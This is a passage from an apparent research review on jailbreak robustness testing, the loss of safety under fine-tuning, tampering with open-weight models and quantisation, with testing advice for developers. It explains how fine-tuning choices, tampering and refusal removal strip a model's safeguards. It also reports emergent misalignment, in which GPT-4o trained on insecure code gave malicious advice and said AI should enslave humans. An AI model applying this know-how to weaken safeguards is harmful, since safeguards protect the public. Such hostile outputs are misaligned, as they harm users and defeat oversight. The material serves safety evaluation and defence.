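- They can revise an attack after each response, within a stated budget of hours or attempts.
- They also attack the model without the defence.
- People check the successful attacks, because attackers can learn to fool the judge instead of the safeguards.
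- The report gives the time and number of attempts before the first success, together with over-refusal and any delay for users.

The third requirement is to separate the defence's contribution from that of the model's own safety training. If attacks succeed 5% of the time without a filter and 4% with it, the filter has lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. In a review of 63 defences, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge defences by this added protection. In their own experiments on two small open models, this protection varied greatly with the model and the attack, and sometimes came with substantial over-refusal and delay. They also found that a filter can block a harmful final answer after the model has already planned harmful steps, stored them in memory or used a tool, so testers of systems that can act have to examine the actions as well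 as the answer.

Fixed attacks have become much less effective against some frontier models, which makes adaptive tests more important. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Disguising the text of a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses.

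### What developers report for current models

OpenAI reports both fixed and adaptive tests of GPT-6 Astra, run without the classifiers that protect the public version. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate a new model's improvement. OpenAI says it chose prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests that were designed to break earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. It partly addresses the problem of training on the test by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to produce training data.

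In the adaptive test, attacking models held conversations with Astra and changed their approach after each reply. OpenAI counted a defence as successful only if Astra avoided giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models. The attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, so this result is better evidence of general robustness than the fixed test. The result still depends on how strong OpenAI's own attackers are.

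A model's measured resistance to prompt injection can vary considerably with the source of the attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of the automated attacks in OpenAI's internal test. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its own public competitions, and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's figure for Astra is higher than OpenAI's failure rate partly because it covers 15 attempts. But if each attempt succeeded independently at the internal test's rate of 0.21%, only about 3% of scenarios would fail within 15 attempts, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist.

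Results from different developers are difficult to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 over campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI measured GPT-5's resistance differently. A buyer comparing two models would need to run the same attacks on both, with the same number of attempts and each provider's normal safeguards switched on.

### Expert time as a measure of robustness

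AISI often measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, instead of only how often an attack succeeds. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by the time of its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers extracted with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the time depends on the experts' skill and luck.

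Other safeguards improved much less. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that safeguards were usually weaker outside biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have invested most in preventing biological misuse. It may also be easier to block, because fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask for the relevant information.

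AISI has since broken a newer model's safeguards, this time in cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks.

The consequences of such a failure are growing as models become more capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated, well-protected company network in every completed run. The network had no human defenders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test did not measure how hard the models are to jailbreak, but it gives an idea of what an attacker might gain by defeating every layer of protection.

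### Whether delaying attackers is enough

A sceptic could say that these defences only delay attackers. Experts have broken every system AISI tested, and most published defences failed against adaptive attacks. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can copy it without spending seven hours on research. Attackers can also turn to a less protected system, or to an open-weight model whose refusals they can easily remove and whose separate classifier, if it has one, they can easily switch off. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

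Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. This is a sensible standard for a claim that a defence is secure, but it doesn't measure how much misuse the defence prevents, which also depends on who the attackers are and what happens while they try to break it.

Most people who want to misuse a model aren't professional jailbreakers, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. Delaying attackers is more valuable when the provider monitors for misuse, because a longer attack gives it more chances to notice. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading to a suspended account, independently of the others. An attacker who needs ten attempts has about a 10% chance of suspension, while one who needs 400 has about a 98% chance. The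 real chances would be lower because attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts.

Attacks that get past the safeguards can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks that disguised the text, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Someone following a dangerous procedure from the model would have more errors to find. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that better ones could preserve more of the model's ability.

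AISI argues more broadly that safeguards are useful for delaying access to dangerous capabilities. The cost of building a model with a given capability tends to fall, so dangerous capabilities will eventually become available without strong safeguards. Protecting the most capable systems in the meantime gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. This helps only if people use the time, and it helps less if comparable unprotected models appear soon afterwards.

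The case for delay seems convincing for hosted frontier models whose provider watches for repeated attempts and fixes weaknesses quickly. It is much weaker for open-weight models, and for kinds of misuse where a jailbreak still takes ten minutes. A developer who relies on delay should therefore measure how long it takes to detect an attack and fix the weakness. If experts need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak but the provider needs three weeks to notice it, anyone who has the jailbreak can use it for most of those three weeks.

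## Why fine-tuning weakens safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data contain nothing harmful, as the first section illustrated with the Alpaca dataset. Qi and colleagues published that result in October 2023, in the first well-known demonstration of the problem. Researchers have since proposed several explanations and tested four of them in some detail.

### The harmless-data experiments

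Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, and the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat with the officially recommended settings. They used Alpaca and Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, for both models. For Llama they also used LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for training models to discuss images. They trained on each dataset for one pass. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst grade.

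| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca, this is a rise from 1 answer to 53. The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which stayed the same before and after training.

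Larger weight updates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a test that covers only a few kinds of harm could miss much of the damage. As the first section noted, deliberately harmful training data did far more damage.

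Later work confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety, but not that it always does. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four more studies that found this effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three narrow tasks. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of chat conversations and to 15.4% after training on database queries, but only to 3.3% after training on school mathematics. The rate for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% on all three tasks. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) opens by claiming that fine-tuning on mathematics problems breaks a model's guardrails, which is too strong for either of these models.

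### The first words of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In their tests, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The probability of a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token).

Safety training can bring this close to zero by lowering only the first factor. If the second factor stays high, anything that raises the first again also brings back the harmful answer.

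Even a base model often behaves safely if its answer begins with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but forcing every answer to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. On harmful answers, the probabilities that base and safety-trained models assigned to each token differed most over the first few tokens.

If this explanation is right, a model that keeps its original probabilities for the first few tokens should also keep its refusals. To test the prediction, the researchers changed the fine-tuning objective so that each token's influence on the weights shrinks as the model departs from its original behaviour. They multiplied the usual training signal by

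w = 2σ(−β × log(p_new / p_old)),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training assign to the target token, and σ again converts a number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, p_new equals p_old and w is 1. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 from the sixth onwards, with an intermediate value for the first. Once a target token has become ten times as probable as it was originally, the training signal falls to 2% of its usual strength if the token is one of the second to fifth, but only to 89% if it comes later.

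The result supported the prediction. After restricted fine-tuning on chat summaries, Llama gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its summaries were nearly as good. After training on database queries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 15.4%. In mathematics, the restriction led to lower accuracy, 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause, this is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning damages only the opening tokens.

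If this explanation is right, safety training that affects more than the opening of an answer should also hold up better under fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This version lost less safety when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safeguards. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. That made the models more resistant to attacks that get past the opening of an answer. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the safety training would survive fine-tuning.

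### A small part of the weights

Another explanation, proposed by Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *LoX*, is that fine-tuning counteracts a few large pieces of the change that safety training made to the weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version, then split the difference for each weight matrix into pieces, ordered by size, using singular value decomposition. Each piece is the product of one column and one row of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has up to 4,096 pieces, but in one version of Llama-2-7B the six largest in each matrix were enough to reproduce the safety-trained model's attack success rate to within one percentage point.

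To measure this, they calculated

R = ‖P_k ΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖,

where ΔW is the total change from the base model, P_k keeps only the part of ΔW in the directions of the k largest safety pieces, and the double bars measure size. R here is a share of the weight change, not the unsafe-response rate of the first section. The prediction is that models whose R falls furthest during fine-tuning lose the most safety.

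Perin and colleagues gave four copies of Llama-2-7B different amounts of safety training, from 22,500 to 65,600 examples, and then fine-tuned all four on school mathematics. R fell in every copy, and the copies in which it fell more also lost more safety. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the copy with the least safety training and 15% of the time against the one with the most. Elsewhere the paper gives 47% and 11% for what appear to be the same two copies, so the exact rates are uncertain.

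A fall in R is also weak evidence that fine-tuning counteracted anything. Suppose that ΔW has size 5, of which 3 lies in the safety directions, so R is 0.6. If fine-tuning adds a change of size 5 in a completely unrelated direction, the total becomes about 7.1 and R falls to 0.42, although the safety part is exactly as large as before. The amount of safety training could also explain both the fall in R and the loss of safety. An intervention gives better support. When the researchers strengthened the six pieces before fine-tuning on Alpaca, the attack success rate afterwards was 9% instead of 32%. (A later section assesses this as a remedy.)

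If these directions served only safety, a developer could block changes to them without affecting useful learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether they do, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the main directions of safety training. Both kinds of update had more effect when restricted to these directions than when restricted to random ones. When the models were trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data, removing these directions from the update reduced mathematical accuracy as well as harmfulness. Any training therefore seems to have large effects in these directions.

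This is compatible with part of the LoX explanation, because a few directions can be essential to safety and still carry much of what a model learns about mathematics. But it is evidence against calling them a separate safety region, and against expecting to protect them without making the model less useful.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate region of activations for harmful prompts, although Aziz and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless prompts along a single direction. Both findings can be true, because two groups of prompts may share most of their activation patterns and still differ consistently along one direction.

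Two more recent explanations cover how ordinary training reaches the sensitive directions. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, the first updates on an unrelated task may avoid these directions almost completely, but the best direction for the next update changes as the weights move. This can gradually turn the training towards the weights that safety depends on. If so, a developer who checks only the first updates would be falsely reassured.

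Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, locate the damage near the model's output. They found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to disturb a pathway that leads the model to refuse a request it recognises as harmful, while general usefulness declined only mildly. They infer that the model still recognises harmful requests, because a few safety examples restore the refusals. Relearning to recognise such requests from scratch would presumably take many more.

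### Resemblance to the safety data

Some harmless datasets weaken a model's safeguards more than others, and the explanations so far don't account for the difference. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that the damage grows when the new data resemble the data used for safety training. They reason that safeguards learned from a narrow set of examples fit those examples too closely, so fine-tuning on similar data easily overwrites the safeguards.

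Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own models from base versions of Llama-2. For each fine-tuning task, they ranked 7,774 safety examples by how similar the model's activations were for the example and the task. They then trained separate copies of the model on the most similar examples, the least similar, or a random selection, in equal numbers. The table shows how often copies trained on 5,000 safety examples gave harmful answers. SAMSum is a set of chat conversations with summaries.

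| Model and stage | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B, after Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, after SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, before fine-tuning | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 13B, after Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, after SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The 7B comparison is cleaner because its copies were almost equally safe before fine-tuning. The 13B copies already differed by about six points, which could account for more than half of the largest gap that Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.33 points. With about 300 test prompts, a difference of 5 points, as found for the 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, would also occur by chance about 20% of the time if the results were separate samples. But the copies whose safety data was most similar to the fine-tuning data ended up less safe in all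 eight comparisons on harmless data, including four with only 1,000 safety examples, so the direction of the effect is fairly credible. With harmful training data, one 7B comparison went the other way.

Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with the total loss of safety. Choosing the least similar safety data lowered the 7B model's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca by 5 percentage points, but fine-tuning still raised that rate by 33 points. Using all 7,774 safety examples lowered the final rate further, to 32.3%.

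The variety of the new data may matter more than its similarity to the safety data. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples that all had the same format raised the rate for the model with all the safety examples from 3.3% to 69.7%, more than twice the rate after training on 52,000 varied Alpaca examples. A company that fine-tunes on examples from a single template can therefore weaken a model's safety even if the dataset is small.

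### Stock refusals as isolated patterns

Developers often train models to refuse every harmful request in much the same way. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, suggest that a model learns such a refusal as an isolated pattern, with little connection to the meaning of the request or to the way the model normally writes. They found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". The most common opening for responses to ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of them.

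If the explanation is right, a model should learn a stock refusal much as it learns any other fixed sentence. The researchers trained a model to respond to harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fluent but irrelevant fixed sentence, or natural safe answers written for each request. Within about 100 training steps, it reproduced both fixed sentences almost perfectly, even for requests it had not seen. It always matched the natural answers far less closely. This is partly because the measure counts overlapping words, and a good natural answer can be worded in many ways.

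They also measured how strongly training on each kind of answer would change the model's weights. For the same four harmful prompts, they calculated the gradient of the output layer, which gives the direction and strength of that change. The similarity column shows how closely each gradient's direction matches that of the fixed refusal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

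| Answer in the training data | Loss | Gradient norm | Similarity to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural safe answer | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The loss measures how improbable an answer is under the model. The fixed refusal was about as improbable as an irrelevant sentence, and training on it would change the output layer about eight times as strongly as training on a natural answer. This fits the idea of an isolated pattern. But the answers also differed in length and in how closely they addressed the request, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the measurements can't separate these causes. A large gradient also shows only that the model has to change a lot to learn an answer, which doesn't mean it will forget the answer quickly.

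To test whether fine-tuning makes models forget their safety training, researchers gave three base models safety training with different kinds of answers, then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the rate of harmful answers before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Natural safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
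| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

All three models ended up safer with natural answers than with fixed refusals, which is what matters to a developer. The evidence that natural answers reduce the loss of safety during harmless fine-tuning is much weaker. Llama lost 26 points with natural answers and 38 with fixed refusals, but Mistral lost nearly the same amount with each (60 and 63), and Qwen lost more with natural answers (30 compared with 26). Much of the advantage therefore existed before the harmless fine-tuning.

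The researchers also checked whether answers to which a model assigns a higher probability are easier to retain. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 when they pooled the results. An answer's probability can therefore explain only part of what the model forgets.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In emergent misalignment, training on bad examples from one narrow subject changes the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected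 set of questions.

The effect of training on insecure code depended on the reason given for writing it. When users in the training examples asked for the code for a security class, the model learned to write insecure code but didn't become hostile elsewhere. This suggests that models learn something about the assistant's intentions from such examples, as well as a programming habit.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal. Betley and colleagues compared a model trained on insecure code with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests more often but gave more hostile answers to ordinary questions. A test of only harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment. The setting also matters, since in Kaplan's experiment the effects of subtly harmful medical advice appeared only when the model answered without reasoning first.

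Later work at OpenAI offered an explanation. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning on bad examples may strengthen a general tendency to write like the malicious ones. The researchers found a pattern of activations associated with toxic characters that became stronger in misaligned models. Adding the pattern to a normal model made it misbehave, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour. This explanation accounts for the spread to unrelated subjects better than a theory about refusals could. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) groups emergent misalignment with another puzzle, Cloud and colleagues' finding that a model can pick up behavioural traits from seemingly unrelated training data.

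### Which explanations fit together

Most explanations for lost refusals describe different parts of the same process. A stock refusal can be an isolated pattern, sit mainly in the first few tokens and depend on a few sensitive directions in the weights, all at the same time. How closely the datasets resemble each other would then affect how much a given task disturbs the refusal. The finding that a few safety examples restore refusals also fits, because the model has to relearn only a short opening.

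The two explanations differ more clearly on what would make safety last. If the main problem is that safety training mostly affects the start of an answer, training a model to return to a stock refusal after a harmful opening should help. If the problem is the stock wording, training on naturally worded answers should help more. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on the same three models. After harmless fine-tuning, the models trained on stock refusals gave harmful answers to between 76% and 85% of requests, compared with 59% to 70% for those trained on natural answers. This favours natural wording, but it isn't decisive, because the stock-refusal training had made two of the base models less safe before the harmless fine-tuning began. Qi, Panda and colleagues applied their version of that training to a model that already refused reliably.

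Fine-tuning on school mathematics hardly affected Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, while fine-tuning on chat summaries weakened them considerably. The idea that stock refusals are simply easy to overwrite doesn't easily explain this difference. Resemblance between the fine-tuning data and the safety data might explain it, but Hsiung and colleagues didn't include mathematics in their comparison. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the same model on several tasks of equal size and measuring whether resemblance or the change in the first few tokens better predicts how much refusals weaken.

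The explanation based on the first few tokens has the strongest support, because protecting those tokens preserved refusals in two model families. The experiments behind all four main explanations used open-weight models with at most 13 billion parameters, and many used the obsolete Llama-2. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuning on insecure code produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, so neither problem is confined to small models. It is unknown whether the same mechanisms operate in current frontier models, which may have deeper safety training and more varied refusals. Outside researchers can't examine these models' weights to find out.

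## Testing a model after fine-tuning

Anyone who fine-tunes a model can measure how much safety it has lost, whatever the mechanism. They can't get this from the original developer's safety report, which describes the original weights, usually with the developer's own system prompt and filters. In the notation of the first section, the report gives R for θ₀, but users of the adapted model get θ₀ + Δθ, which the developer has never seen.

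A tester can fill the gap with this procedure:

1. Test the original model on harmful and harmless prompts, with the system prompt and sampling settings that the finished product will use.
2. Write down the lowest acceptable task accuracy and the highest acceptable rates of unsafe responses and over-refusal.
3. Fine-tune with at least two settings, such as two learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights). Save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after every pass through the data.
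4. Run the same prompts and the same judge on every checkpoint.
5. Repeat the best run with another random seed, which changes things like the order of the training examples.
6. Test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.
7. Repeat the test after every later update, whether it changes the training data, the original model or the system prompt.

After an update, the tester should compare the new version with the original model as well as with the previous version. If four updates each raise the unsafe-response rate by one percentage point, each could pass a test that allows a rise of up to 1.5 points over the previous version, even though the rate has risen by four points in total.

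### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model to sort claims. It needs at least 90% accuracy and will accept up to 3% unsafe responses and 8% over-refusal. It tests six checkpoints on 600 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, with these invented results:

| Learning rate | Passes | Task accuracy | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 71% | 2.0% | 6% |
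| Low | 1 | 84% | 2.3% | 6% |
| Low | 2 | 90% | 2.7% | 6% |
| Low | 3 | 91% | 3.3% | 5% |
| High | 1 | 90% | 6.5% | 4% |
| High | 2 | 91% | 8.0% | 3% |
| High | 3 | 91% | 7.2% | 3% |

One pass at the high learning rate and two at the low rate give the same accuracy, but the model trained at the high rate gives 39 harmful answers and the other gives 16. The insurer should keep the low-rate model, the only checkpoint within all three limits. If it had looked only at accuracy, it would have chosen among the three checkpoints at 91%, which all break the safety limit. Looking only at over-refusal would also have misled it, because the high learning rate made the model refuse fewer requests of all kinds, including harmful ones.

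The difference between two and three passes at the low rate is only four answers, which could easily be chance. Picking the best of several checkpoints also tends to favour one that scored well partly by chance, so the final test needs new prompts.

Results vary a good deal between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes over the Dolly dataset, the small model Llama-3.2-1B complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A tester who compared two settings with one run each could mistake this variation for an effect of the settings.

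There is no reliable rule for when to stop training either. In those experiments, the harm either stayed at its raised level or kept growing over five passes through the training data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm usually grew in the first one or two passes and then shrank. By the fifth pass, the paper's two 8-billion-parameter models were on average about as safe as before fine-tuning.

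### When a safety score measures something else

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B had a harmful-response rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%. But the model had lost the ability to write a normal answer. Training on this task had taught models to answer almost everything with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

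Reading a sample of the answers would reveal whether the model gives multiple-choice answers to other kinds of prompt. Harmless prompts would also show this, for example if the model replies "B" to a request for a recipe. The researchers recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. If the product will only answer multiple-choice questions, the tester can write the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions too.

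The choice of test prompts can change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests from another benchmark. A company should therefore test with more than one set of prompts, including requests its own users might make.

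### The worst version of an open-weight model

A developer who releases a model's weights has to consider what a capable person could deliberately do to its safeguards. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing, or 7,560 trials in all. For each pairing, they kept the setting with the highest StrongREJECT harmfulness score, excluding any that lowered the model's score by more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The limit is relative, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5% after tampering.

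Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74 out of 1. Smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores between 0.86 and 0.93, so the larger models were not protected by their size. One kind of tampering did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, so a developer who tried only that kind would have missed the worst case for the other seven. A search of 40 settings doesn't cover every possibility, so an attacker might do more damage.

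The ability limit matters because StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Without the limit, the search can favour a model that complies with every request but answers few questions correctly. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%, fell from 59% to 18% without the limit. Such a model looks dangerous on StrongREJECT but would be little help to anyone trying to do harm.

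MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability. When it fell by 10% or more, four other ability tests fell by as much in 79–89% of cases. The 10% limit is imprecise, though, because Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, which gives a single score a margin of error of about 4 points. That is nearly the whole 4.5 points that a model scoring 45% is allowed to lose.

Developers also need to measure a model's ability before tampering. One hardened version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but before any tampering it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version.

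### How far the harm measures agree

Hossain and colleagues report most results with StrongREJECT alone. They justify this by showing that increases in its score correlate with increases on three other harm measures, at 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54. These correlations are high enough to support the main finding, since tampering raised the scores by large amounts, but too low for ranking similar models. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, two measures with a correlation of 0.54 agree on which of two tampered models got worse by more about 70% of the time, and two with a correlation of 0.71 agree about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

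A developer shouldn't choose between two models because one scores 0.03 lower on a single measure, or call a model resistant because one measure barely changed.

### Why post-training helped Qwen3 and not Llama-3

Post-training is everything a developer does to turn a base model into an assistant, including safety training. After malicious tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models had lower harm scores than their base versions, while post-trained Llama-3 models had higher ones. The parts of the StrongREJECT score, including specificity and convincingness, which are each rated from 1 to 5, help to explain this difference.

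| Model after malicious tampering | Refused | Specificity | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 9% | 4.76 | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 15% | 4.60 | 4.51 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 10% | 4.78 | 4.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 10% | 4.82 | 4.75 |

Post-training teaches a model both to refuse harmful requests and to answer other requests well. In Qwen3-4B, some of the refusals remained after tampering. By the StrongREJECT formula, they account for a little over 60% of the difference from the base model, and weaker answers account for the rest. In Llama-3-8B, post-training left no extra refusals after tampering, but the skill of answering remained and made the harmful answers slightly better.

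The difference for Llama-3-8B is only about 0.01 on the overall score. It is larger for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but the post-trained version of that model also refused less often than the base version (12% compared with 20%), so better answers explain only part of the difference. Qwen3's developers haven't disclosed the details of their safety training, so outsiders can't tell which part of it lasted.

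A low score after tampering can also just mean that a model is not very capable. Under malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model gave poorer answers.

### Lost refusals and dangerous ability

TamperBench shows that tampering removes refusals, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting model could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually reported how often the released version refused, which is weak evidence of how the model would behave after an attacker retrained it.

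The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. In that role, they made one version that almost never refused and others with further training in biology or cybersecurity. Comparing these with the released model separates the effect of removing refusals from the effect of further training. In an invented example, the released model scores 0% on a test of dangerous knowledge, the version without refusals 25%, and the version with further training 30%. Removing refusals would have exposed 25 percentage points of ability that the model already had, and further training would have added 5.

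On long questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a web browser. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

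The original model had never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training raised its score on professional-level hacking exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. No version completed a simulated network attack without hints.

OpenAI then asked whether the retrained model reached the company's "High" risk threshold, and whether it was more dangerous than models people could already download. It scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on almost every test, and o3 was itself below the threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model didn't reach the threshold either. On most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score.

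This is much better evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate, but it could overstate or understate the risk. The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was. They also had limited training data and simple tools, so a later attacker might get more capability from the weights, which OpenAI can't recall. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. A developer releasing weights now would need to compare them with current models rather than those of 2025.

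### Compression

Developers often save memory by storing each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. The text usually reads as well as before, so developers may miss a loss of safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared text quality and refusals across 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular four-bit methods. The six models tested had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

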